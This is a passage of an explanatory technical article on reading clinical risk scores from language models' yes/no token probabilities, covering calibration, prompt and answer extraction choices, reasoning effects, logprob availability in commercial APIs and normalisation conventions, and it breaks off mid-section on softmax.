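# Reading clinical risk from a language model's yes/no token probabilities: normalisation, calibration and recalibration

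## Risk, calibration and next-word probabilities

Large language models produce text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next. Medical researchers have used these probabilities to estimate patients' risk. They give a model a patient's record, ask whether the patient will die, return to hospital or turn out to have a disease, and take the probability of the word "yes" as the risk. The method needs no training data from the hospital and works for any outcome that can be put as a question, but the estimated risk often differs from how often the outcome occurs.

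Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested this method on cancer patients leaving hospital. They gave the discharge summaries to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had it choose between POSITIVE for likely survival past the 90th day and NEGATIVE for likely death, so NEGATIVE was equivalent to answering "yes" when asked whether the patient would die. The summaries came from 14,164 patient records at a Boston hospital, and 16% of the patients died within the 90 days. On the test records, the scores ranked patients well. Averaged over eleven kinds of cancer, a patient who died scored higher than one who survived about 86% of the time. Yet the model gave death a score of at least 0.5 for 36% of patients, and fewer than half of those patients could have died, since only 16% of all patients did. The model's predictions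 were right for 75% of patients, while predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 84%.

So a score of 0.6 from this model was plainly informative, and plainly not a 60% chance of death.

### What a risk score is for

A clinical risk score is a number between 0 and 1 meant to be the probability that a patient has, or will have, some outcome. Doctors want one to help them make decisions. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial of 20,506 cancer patients in which oncologists received prompts to discuss illness and priorities with patients whom a machine-learning model rated at high risk of death. These conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of encounters with high-risk patients.

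Acting on a score takes a cut-off, the treatment threshold, and the threshold carries a judgement about harms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%. Nine men have a needless biopsy for each cancer found, so the doctor in effect rates a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. More generally, a threshold *t* suits someone for whom

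t / (1 − t) = harm of intervening needlessly / harm of missing a case.

Reasonable people choose different risk thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians from several countries settled on a range of 5% to 40% for extensive surgery on a possibly cancerous ovarian tumour. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, while 40% means accepting up to three for every two cancers.

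A threshold of this kind is useful only if the score has the right absolute value. For example, the 2018 American cholesterol guideline, as summarised in *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation*, sorted adults by their ten-year risk of disease from narrowed arteries. Between 5% and 7.5%, doctors were to consider drugs only for people with additional risk factors; from 7.5% up to 20%, the guideline favoured drug treatment after discussion with the patient. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* reports that the equations used to estimate this risk overestimated it by 40% to 80%. A person with a true risk of 6% would then get an estimate between 8.4% and 10.8%, which falls in the higher band.

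### Ranking well and being right

Statisticians distinguish two properties of a risk score, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 86 times in 100 that Zhan and colleagues found is an AUROC of 0.858.

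Calibration is agreement between the scores and observed frequencies. Of the patients scored 0.2, about 20% should have the outcome. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, write the condition as

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r for every value r that the score takes,

where Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. There are several ways to measure how far a set of scores falls short of this, and they need a discussion of their own.

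An invented example shows how far apart the two virtues can be. Suppose a model sorts 300 patients into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Observed frequency | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| High | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The model ranks the three groups perfectly, but every score is far too high. Replacing the scores with the observed frequencies would make calibration exact but leave the AUROC at 0.76, because the AUROC depends only on the order. A doctor with a 20% treatment threshold, however, would treat all 300 patients using the model's scores and only the 100 in the high group using the corrected ones. The AUROC is equally insensitive to scores that are too low. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUROC would not change, but a man at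 40% risk would be told that his risk is 4% and would decline the biopsy.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham selected 206 because it overestimated risk. A health service choosing by AUROC alone would have picked NICE Framingham, the worse model.

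### Calibrated for whom?

A score is calibrated only for a particular group of patients. Prevalence, the share of a population that has the outcome, differs between clinics and diseases, and the observed frequency behind any given score tends to change with it. If each of the 14,164 records in Zhan and colleagues' data were given a score of 0.16, the scores would be calibrated over the whole collection, because 16% of the patients died. But they could not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and they would be wrong for most subgroups. For example, 6.5% of the breast cancer patients died, compared with 27.4% of those with pancreatic cancer.

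A model's calibration can worsen over time, as it can between places. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011 in Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) retell this case in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* and note that the AUROC showed no systematic decline over those years. They also observe that, in practice, calibration is more fragile than AUROC when a model is used in a new setting.

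Any predictor faces this problem, but it is more awkward for a language model. A conventional risk model is at least fitted to outcomes from one known population, whereas a language model is trained on a huge collection of text, and the prompt may contain little or nothing about the hospital, the decade or the mix of patients. Cruz and colleagues described the population in their prompts because one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to different populations at once.

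### Where the probability of a word comes from

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After reading the prompt it computes one raw number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary has V tokens with logits z₁ to z_V, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)).

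Exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is simply the difference between the two logits:

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = z(yes) − z(no).

If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no", regardless of the other tokens' logits. Many studies keep only these two probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, which discards the probability of every other token.

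The logits come from the model's last internal state, a long list of numbers computed from the prompt. Each token has its own fixed row of weights, and its logit is the sum of the state's numbers multiplied by those weights. For risk scores, Zhan and colleagues conclude that the difference between two answer words' logits is also a weighted sum of the internal state, with weights that are the same for every patient and that nobody fitted to patients' outcomes.

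A language model is trained on an enormous quantity of text. At each position, training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This maximises the average of log p(y | x), where x is the text so far and y is the next token. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describe the same objective for clinical models, with x a patient's features and y the patient's response, and explain that a model trained well this way approximates the true distribution of y given x in its training data. Both kinds of model therefore learn real probabilities, but a clinical model learns how often similar patients die, while a language model learns how often similar text continues with a given word.

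A language model can also learn clinical calibration if it is trained further on patients labelled with their outcomes. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer token, so, as *TRIAGE* (2026) points out, each patient's outcome directly adjusts the probability later used as the risk score. Without this training, the answer probabilities "have not been fitted to clinical outcomes or event prevalence" (*ViSTA*, 2026).

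### Three probabilities under one name

Papers on this subject use "the model's probability" for at least three things: the probability that a given word comes next, which the softmax gives; the probability that the model's answer is correct, often called its confidence; and the probability that the patient has the outcome, which is what the doctor wants to know.

If a patient has a 20% chance of dying within 90 days, the patient's risk is 0.2. The better one-word answer to "Will this patient die within 90 days?" is "no", and the correct confidence in that answer is 0.8, because it will be right for 80% of such patients. The next-word probability need not match either figure. Nearly all careful doctors limited to one word would answer "no" for this patient. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would therefore put nearly all its probability on "no" and almost none on "yes", even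 though one in five such patients would die.

Sometimes the next-word probability carries no information about the patient. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into sentences and asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, with A for yes and B for no. The scores read from the answer letters all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, and the mean AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Sepsis was present in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%, so a score near 0.33 was about 10 percentage points too low for sepsis and 17 and 22 points too high for the other two. Both models are now old, and their input was mostly bare measurements. Newer models reading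 fuller records rank patients much better, as the cancer study shows, but their scores are still word probabilities.

Confidence and risk are harder to tell apart, because on a yes/no question a perfect model's confidence in "no" is one minus the risk. They differ in what the uncertainty is about. An exam might ask which drug a patient in anaphylactic shock should receive first. The answer is always adrenaline, so a model that gives adrenaline a probability of 0.7 is uncertain about something settled, and a better model would give it a probability closer to 1. Statisticians call this model uncertainty, and learning reduces it.

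On the day a man with pancreatic cancer leaves hospital, nobody can know whether he will die within 90 days. Two men with identical summaries can have different outcomes, and Chen and colleagues call this uncertainty in the outcomes themselves aleatoric. A better model may use the summary to move away from the 27% risk for pancreatic cancer patients in general. It should move to 0 or 1 only if the record justifies it, and for some patients 0.27 is the best possible score.

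Cruz and colleagues argue against judging risk scores by question-answering benchmarks, mainly because the two tasks call for different levels of confidence. An accurate model must be highly confident to be calibrated when every question has a settled answer, but when outcomes are uncertain, even the best possible predictor will often have low confidence. Good performance on questions with settled answers is therefore weak evidence of good performance on uncertain outcomes.

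Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested one model on both medical questions and patient risk. MedJev is a decision model, which returns probabilities over listed options in a single pass and writes no text. On three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, it chose the right answer 72% to 80% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points on average. The researchers also gave it a year of records for each patient, ending 24 hours after admission, and asked whether the patient would die in hospital. The AUROC was 0.926, at least as good as that of conventional models trained on up to 1,000 labelled admissions. The average score was 0.312, but only 2.6% of the patients died.

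## From a patient record to probabilities for "yes" and "no"

To get a risk score from a language model, a researcher turns the patient's record into text, adds a question with a fixed set of answers, runs the model and reads the probability of each answer from the output. Choices at each step can change the score. Zhan and colleagues describe their choices in enough detail to follow the process from start to finish.

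### Turning the record into text

A hospital record contains notes, laboratory tables, prescriptions and codes. Zhan and colleagues used only the discharge summary. Lee and colleagues wrote out a year of coded events in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields, covering the patient's history, care units, laboratory measurements and medications. *TRIAGE* gave the model a list of measurements from patients in intensive care, one variable at a time, leaving out the many that had not been taken.

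Researchers must also set a prediction time, after which no text is included, and count the outcome from there. Zhan and colleagues used the time of discharge or the time the discharge summary appeared in the record, whichever was later. A summary may not be ready when the patient leaves, so using the time of discharge for everyone would sometimes have given the model a document that did not yet exist at the prediction time. They excluded patients who had died by the prediction date and counted deaths on days 1 to 90 after it.

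Text from after the prediction time can give away the outcome. This is called leakage, and it makes a score look better than it will be in a hospital, where the later information isn't available yet. Lee and colleagues asked about death in hospital 24 hours after admission, so they removed the diagnoses and billing groups that are added to the record at discharge. When they asked whether an emergency patient would be admitted, they also removed demographic fields that exist only for admitted patients, because the presence of such a field would have revealed the outcome.

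Discharge to a hospice is a borderline case. Discharge summaries state where the patient went next, and Zhan and colleagues found that 103 of the 121 lung cancer patients who went to a hospice died within 90 days. The destination was already in the summary at the prediction time, so using it was not leakage, but it would have been if the model had been predicting risk at admission. Even at discharge, a score adds little for a patient whose doctors have already arranged end-of-life care. The researchers kept these patients in the main analysis and then repeated it without them. Removing 176 test records, 149 of which ended in death, lowered the mean AUROC from 0.858 to 0.840, so the model's ranking did not depend much on them.

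Long notes may have to be cut. Zhan and colleagues allowed each summary 3,000 tokens, and 37% to 66% of the summaries in each cancer group were longer. They kept the first 2,000 tokens and the last 1,000, because the end of a summary usually contains the discharge diagnoses and the destination. Cutting every note after 3,000 tokens would have lost those lines for about half the patients. Their method could still lose a complication described in the middle of a long note. However, considerable shortening seems to affect the ranking little. When Qwen3-8B first condensed each shortened note to 250 words or fewer, the mean AUROC was 0.854.

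### Asking for one of two answers

The prompt in Zhan and colleagues' study told the model that it was an oncologist, gave it the note and asked it to answer POSITIVE (survival) or NEGATIVE (death). These labels are easy to confuse, because a positive medical test usually means that the disease is present, and the researchers themselves treat death as the positive outcome in their statistics. A program that took the probability of POSITIVE as the risk of death would reverse the ranking, and an AUROC of 0.858 would become 0.142. "Yes" and "no" are safer, as long as the question names the outcome and the period.

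A model may not keep to the permitted answers. It may, for example, begin with a sentence about the patient's condition. To prevent this, Zhan and colleagues pre-filled the start of the model's reply with the words "The correct answer is", so that the model only had to complete the sentence.

An answer can also be longer than one token. Qwen3-8B splits the two answer words, and their first pieces are NEG and POS. Those pieces are different, so the first one is enough to tell the answers apart. It would not be enough if the permitted answers were "discharged home" and "discharged to a nursing home". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each computed with the earlier pieces already in place:

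P(answer) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 | piece 1) × P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each additional token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1. Lee and colleagues avoided this by labelling the options with single-token letters and reading the letters' logits.

### Finding the answer in the output

Zhan and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, so it always wrote the most probable token, and stopped it after four tokens. At each position they recorded the 20 most probable tokens and their probabilities.

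Even after the pre-filled words, Qwen3-8B always wrote an opening quotation mark or the asterisks that mark bold type before the answer. At the first position, punctuation was at the top of the list of probable tokens, and the answer words were further down or missing. The researchers therefore read the score at the first position where the most probable token was one of the two answers.

They had made this mistake in an early pilot of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which considered only the first position, and they do not compare its figures with the later ones. The model's internal state before the quotation mark already contains most of the answer. In Qwen3-8B, the log-odds of death computed from that state (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities) had a correlation of 0.988 with the log-odds read one position later, and both ranked patients equally well. Despite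 the high correlation, the two sets of scores are not necessarily equal.

At the position where the model gives its answer, the same answer may appear as several different tokens. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually give a word different tokens with and without a space before it, and capital letters also change the token. For example, "yes", " yes" and "Yes" are usually three different tokens.

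| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" after a space | 0.55 |
| "Yes" after a space | 0.12 |
| "Yes" without a space | 0.10 |
| "YES" | 0.08 |
| "No" without a space | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.10 |

A program that looked up only the most probable form of "yes" would report 0.12, but the model gave "yes" 0.30 across all its forms. Zhan and colleagues removed spaces, quotation marks and asterisks, then added up the probabilities of the listed tokens beginning with NEG and, separately, those beginning with POS. Their score is the NEG total divided by the sum of the two totals. Matching the beginnings of words also handles answers split across tokens, but it can match too many tokens. In a yes/no prompt, a rule that accepted every token beginning with "no" would also count "not" and "normal".

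The limit of 20 tokens matters most for patients with extreme scores. If nearly all the probability is on death, the survival answer may drop off the list and count as zero. Every patient this happens to scores exactly 1, so they cannot be ranked against each other. The error in the probability is small, because a missing token cannot be more probable than the 20th token on the list. On the log-odds scale, however, 0.999 and 0.99999 are about as far apart as 0.5 and 0.99. Differences near 1 were important in this study because the cut-offs that gave the best accuracy were all 0.998 or higher. Anyone who runs an open model can avoid the limit by reading the answer tokens' logits directly.

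Some replies contain no usable answer. Zhan and colleagues could score every reply from Qwen3-8B and all but one from Qwen3-32B, and they excluded that patient. Smaller and older models can do worse. In *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) tested open models mainly on medical examination questions. Fewer than 10% of replies broke the required format in every case except Qwen2-7B on the American licensing examination. Excluding the failures can bias the results if those records differ from the rest, so any study should report how many there were.

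Even with a fixed prompt and a temperature of 0, the score can vary from one computer to another. Zhan and colleagues scored 120 lung cancer patients on two sets of graphics cards. The scores had a correlation of at least 0.999 and the AUROCs were within 0.003 of each other, but one patient's score differed by 0.09, which is enough to move someone across a treatment threshold. Many patients can also receive the same score. Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B gave only 137 different scores to the 3,228 patients in the *TRIAGE* experiment.

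### When the model reasons first

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. One practical difficulty is that the answer then has no fixed position, so a program has to search for it. Gu and colleagues excluded chain-of-thought prompts from their study for this reason.

The harder problem is what the probability means once the program has found it. A model computes each token's probability from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. If *r* stands for one chain of reasoning, the number at the answer position is P(yes | record, r). The probability of "yes" given the record alone is an average over all the chains the model might have written, weighted by how likely each one is:

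P(yes | record) = sum over all r of P(r | record) × P(yes | record, r).

Suppose three in ten reasoning chains end in a prediction that the patient will die and seven in a prediction that the patient will live, and the model then gives the matching answer with near certainty. The average score across runs is about 0.3, but any single run gives a score close to 0 or 1.

*TRIAGE* measured this effect on 3,228 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, asking gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B whether each would die in hospital. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the more likely answer ranged widely between 0.5 and 1. When they reasoned first, it was close to 1 for most patients. For gpt-oss-120b it was never below 0.9998, so every patient's score was at most 0.0002 or at least 0.9998. Such scores are little more than yes/no labels, so a doctor cannot use them to tell which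 of two patients predicted to survive is in more danger.

One cause is that the reasoning often ends by stating the outcome, which the answer token then repeats. As the judge, gpt-oss-120b identified a closing verdict in 71.7% of its own chains and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b was just as certain about the 28% of patients whose reasoning had no closing verdict. Chains also tended to argue for one side only. In an example from another set of intensive care records, gpt-oss-120b wrote two chains for the same patient. One listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, while the other listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival.

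The usual way to get a graded score again is to sample many reasoning chains and take the share that answer "yes". Averaging the answer probabilities instead would make little difference if nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1. Ten runs allow only eleven possible scores, and the share can vary a lot by chance. If the true share is 0.2, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 0.13. With 30 runs it is still 0.07.

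With ten runs per patient, *TRIAGE* reports AUROCs of 0.760 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.693 for Qwen3-14B. The average gap between the scores and the observed frequency of death was 24 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 58 for Qwen3-14B. Only about 13% of patients in this dataset died, so a gap of 58 points must come mainly from predicting death far too often. Averaging therefore reduces the random variation between reasoning chains but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Asking the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes lowered the gap for gpt-oss-120b to 21 points and left the gap for Qwen3-14B at about 58.

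The researchers also tried to fix the problem by training a small model to write the case for survival and the case for death separately, in either order, and then give the answer token without first stating a verdict. The answer probability still depends on the preceding reasoning, but that reasoning no longer states the answer. This training requires data from patients with known outcomes, so it loses the main advantage of using a ready-made model.

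### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read its token probabilities, with or without reasoning. Commercial models return only what their providers allow, and this has changed several times. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did not return token probabilities. Google then added the feature to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service, so that developers could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).

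Newer Gemini models no longer return log probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly failed with a message that the model did not support them. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a fault or a decision, and was told that the removal from the 3.x models was intended. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread reported that they had disappeared from version 2.5 as well.

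According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests for token probabilities are supported only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they are the only models in the GPT-6 family that can supply a yes/no probability, and only when they answer without reasoning.

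An API may not return usable token probabilities even when its documentation allows them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested several earlier models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they had written but failed when asked for two or more alternatives, although a later post says that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20. Without the alternatives, if the model writes "No" with a probability of 0.7, the probability of "Yes" could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Requiring a fixed output format can also cause problems. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a developer received token probabilities for ordinary replies but an empty list when using a schema, a formal description of the permitted output.

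Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores the settings that request token probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. It gives no error message, so a program can run to the end without collecting any scores.

Patient privacy is another reason to use open models. Zhan and colleagues worked with hospital records under a data use agreement, and they ran every model on hardware they controlled so that no patient's text went to an outside company. Researchers who use the strongest commercial models have to count repeated answers or ask for a percentage to get a probability. In *TRIAGE*, the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are percentages that the model wrote in its replies.

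## Normalising between the two answers

Once the program has found the answer, a researcher has two numbers for each patient: the total probability of "yes" in all its spellings, *a*, and the total probability of "no", *b*. They rarely add up to exactly 1, because the model gives some probability to every other token in its vocabulary. The remainder, 1 − a − b, is the leftover probability. The usual way to deal with it is to divide:

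two-option score = a / (a + b).

If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.20, the two-option score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60 for "yes" and 0.40 for "no". The two scores add up to 1.

### Why the other tokens drop out

Let z(yes) and z(no) be the logits of the two answers, and let S be the sum of the exponentials of all the logits in the vocabulary. The softmax function gives

a = exp(z(yes)) / S and b = exp(z(no)) / S.

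S is in the denominator of both, so it cancels when a is divided by a + b:

a / (a + b) = exp(z(yes)) / (exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z(yes)) leaves

a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(yes) − z(no)))).

The normalised score, P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), is the logistic function of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of −2 gives 0.12. The score doesn't depend on any other token's logit, so a model that gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.006 and 0.004 and puts 99% of its probability on other tokens.

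The denominator also cancels when a and b are sums over several spellings, because it is the same for every token's probability. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four open models the measurements of 768 women and asked for one word, HIGH or LOW, for each woman's risk of diabetes. They added up the probabilities of each word's spellings and calculated the two-option score, a/(a + b). They also recorded its log-odds, ln(a) − ln(b), which always ranks patients in the same order as the score.

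The two-option score is the conditional probability that the model answers "yes", given that it answers either "yes" or "no". If a researcher sampled thousands of replies to the same question from the model's token probabilities and kept only those beginning with "yes" or "no", the share beginning with "yes" would approach the two-option score.

### Four conventions and two patients

Some studies skip the division and use the raw score a. Others use only the probability of the answer the model gave. The choice can change which of two patients appears to be at greater risk.

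| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" (a) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "no" (b) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leftover probability | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Raw score | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Two-option score | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Complement rule | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Patient 2 has the higher risk by the raw score, but patient 1 has the higher risk by the two-option score. Patient 1's raw score is low because half of the probability went to words that don't answer the question, which the two-option score excludes.

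The raw score gives patient 1 a 0.30 probability of the outcome and a 0.20 probability of avoiding it, but these should sum to 1. It also has no fixed cut-off that matches the model's own answers. If no other token has a probability above 0.30, the model answers "yes" for patient 1, whose raw score is 0.30, and "no" for patient 2, whose raw score is 0.40. A two-option score above 0.5 always means that "yes" was more probable than "no".

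The complement rule comes from Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B predict three outcomes, including death within 30 days among patients with sepsis, for which the model had to reply "survives" or "dies". They added up the log probabilities of the tokens in the reply, converted the sum into a probability P, and gave the other outcome 1 − P. This is convenient because it needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, which some commercial interfaces return even when they withhold those of the alternatives.

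Under the rule, patient 1 gets the answer "yes" and a risk of 0.30, while patient 2 gets the answer "no" and a risk of 0.50, so the patient predicted to have the outcome gets the lower risk. This happens because the rule assigns all the leftover probability to the answer the model did not give. When the two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can therefore change the risk greatly. With 0.31 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", the risk is 0.31. If the two figures swap places, the model answers "no" and the risk becomes 0.69.

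Bigan and Dufour report that every reply matched one of the two permitted outcomes exactly. The leftover probability could still have been large, because a model that always writes the most probable token would also have given a correctly formatted "yes" for patient 1. Their scores are better evidence that the leftover was small, since most were close to 0 or 1 and an answer with a probability near 1 leaves little for other words.

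Cruz and colleagues dealt with another source of error, the order in which the prompt lists the options. They labelled the options A and B, computed the two-option score from the probabilities of the two letters, then repeated this with the options swapped and averaged the two scores. If "yes" scores 0.70 as option A and 0.50 as option B, the average is 0.60.

The order in which a prompt lists the two answers can greatly affect the result. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, asked three open models to answer "true" or "false" to whether the conclusion of a cancer scan report was consistent with its findings. When they listed "false" before "true" and kept the wording of the prompt the same, the share of sound reports that Gemma 3 wrongly flagged rose from 16.3% to 71.1%. Qwen3's rate rose from 14.7% to 35.2%, while Llama 3.3's fell slightly,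 from 28.0% to 25.0%. Because the effect differs so much between models, no single fixed adjustment can correct for it, and dividing by a + b doesn't remove it either.

Averaging the probabilities from the two answer orders removes an order effect only approximately. Suppose a patient's log-odds would be −2 without an order effect, which is a probability of 0.12, and that listing "yes" first adds 1.5 while listing it second subtracts 1.5. The two probabilities are then 0.38 and 0.03, which average 0.20. Averaging the log-odds would give exactly −2. A real order effect may not be this symmetrical, but for low-risk patients the average probability will tend to be too high.

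### How much the choice matters

The raw score is the two-option score multiplied by a + b. The gap between them is therefore

two-option score − raw score = two-option score × leftover probability,

which can never be larger than the leftover probability itself. The same limit applies to the gap between the two-option score and the complement rule. If "yes" and "no" together have 0.98, the choice between these three conventions moves a patient's score by 0.02 at most.

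Warr and colleagues tested the effect of normalising on clinical text. Their test set had 11,500 reports: 3,000 real ones and 8,500 copies with an inserted error, such as "left" for "right". They used the raw probability of "false" as the score for an error. The probabilities of "true" and "false" added up to about 1, so dividing by their total did not change the calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the observed frequency of errors. The total was probably close to 1 because the model had to write a short labelled field, and by the time it reached the answer, hardly anything except "true" or "false" could follow.

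The scores were still poorly calibrated. With six worked examples in the prompt, the average calibration gap was 8.5 percentage points for Qwen3, 13.7 for Llama 3.3 and 18.5 for Gemma 3. Also, whether a report contains an inserted error is already settled when the model is asked, unlike whether a patient will die.

In Liu and colleagues' study, HIGH and LOW together had at least 0.999 of the probability on average in every model, and at least 0.98 for every patient and prompt, so raw and two-option scores would have been almost identical there too.

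Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) got a different result with medical images in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*. They asked models yes/no questions about X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and tissue slides, and compared how well raw and two-option scores ranked the images. The AUROCs below are for MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, averaged over the findings in each dataset.

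| Dataset | Images | Two-option score | Raw score | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.819 | 0.777 | Two-option |
| DERM12345 | Skin | 0.701 | 0.637 | Two-option |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.654 | 0.607 | Two-option |
| MIMIC | Chest X-rays | 0.658 | 0.666 | Raw |
| NCT-CRC-HE | Tissue | 0.783 | 0.796 | Raw |
| G1020 | Eye | 0.494 | 0.489 | Neither |

The two columns differ, so a + b must have varied from image to image. Multiplying by a constant would not have changed the order of the images. Wienholt and colleagues regard the probability of other words as noise, which fits the three datasets where removing it helped by 0.04 to 0.06. That view fits the MIMIC X-rays and the tissue slides less well. There the leftover probability seems to have carried a little information about the images, although the raw score's advantage was only about 0.01.

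The study compared only rankings, so it doesn't show which score is better calibrated. There appears to be no published comparison of raw and two-option scores for outcomes predicted from patient records, such as death or readmission. For those outcomes, the best guide to choosing a score is how much probability the model gives to tokens other than yes and no in the data at hand. If that probability is tiny for every patient, the two scores are nearly equal and either can be used.

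### What a large leftover probability means

A two-option score of 0.60 looks the same whether "yes" and "no" together had all the probability or half a percent of it. In the second case the score depends on the ratio between two very improbable words, and something has usually gone wrong before normalisation. The program may have read the wrong position or missed some spellings of the answers. The model may also have been about to write something else, such as that the record contains too little information to say.

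*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, reports that raw label probabilities gave a misleading picture of calibration, which improved considerably after normalising. The study began with the idea that the leftover probability should count, because an unsure model might spread its probability over other words. It rejected this idea because the total probability on the answer labels depended more on how well the model understood the task than on its general uncertainty. The questions had settled answers, so the result is weak evidence about patients' risk.

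According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), listing the permitted answers in the prompt greatly increases their total probability but does not always make the model more accurate. When little probability is left for other answers, the model is using the requested format, but it can still be wrong about the patient.

When an answer falls outside the 20 tokens that an interface returns, the leftover probability is uncertain too, and a program has to substitute a value for the missing answer. For survey questions with several options, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) subtracted the probabilities of all 20 tokens from 1, shared the remainder among the missing options up to a cap, and rescaled the options to add up to 1. When none of the options was on the list, it gave them all the same probability.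 In a yes/no question, this last step would give a patient a score of 0.5 when the output contained no information about the answer, and anyone reading the results later would mistake the patient for a borderline case.

Studies should therefore report the leftover probability along with the scores. Liu and colleagues set a good example by reporting, in one sentence, the mean total yes/no probability for each language model and the lowest total in any run. The lowest total is useful because an average close to 1 can hide a few patients for whom the model was not answering the question. It would also help to report the totals separately for patients with and without the outcome. If the leftover probability is larger among patients who died, raw scores will understate their risk more than other patients' risk. When the leftover probability is large, it makes sense to look at the most probable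 tokens and correct the prompt or the program before normalising.

### Softmax applied to probabilities

Another way to make two numbers add up to 1 is to apply the softmax function to them. This is correct for logits. It is also correct for log probabilities, which are what commercial interfaces return, because the exponential undoes the logarithm:
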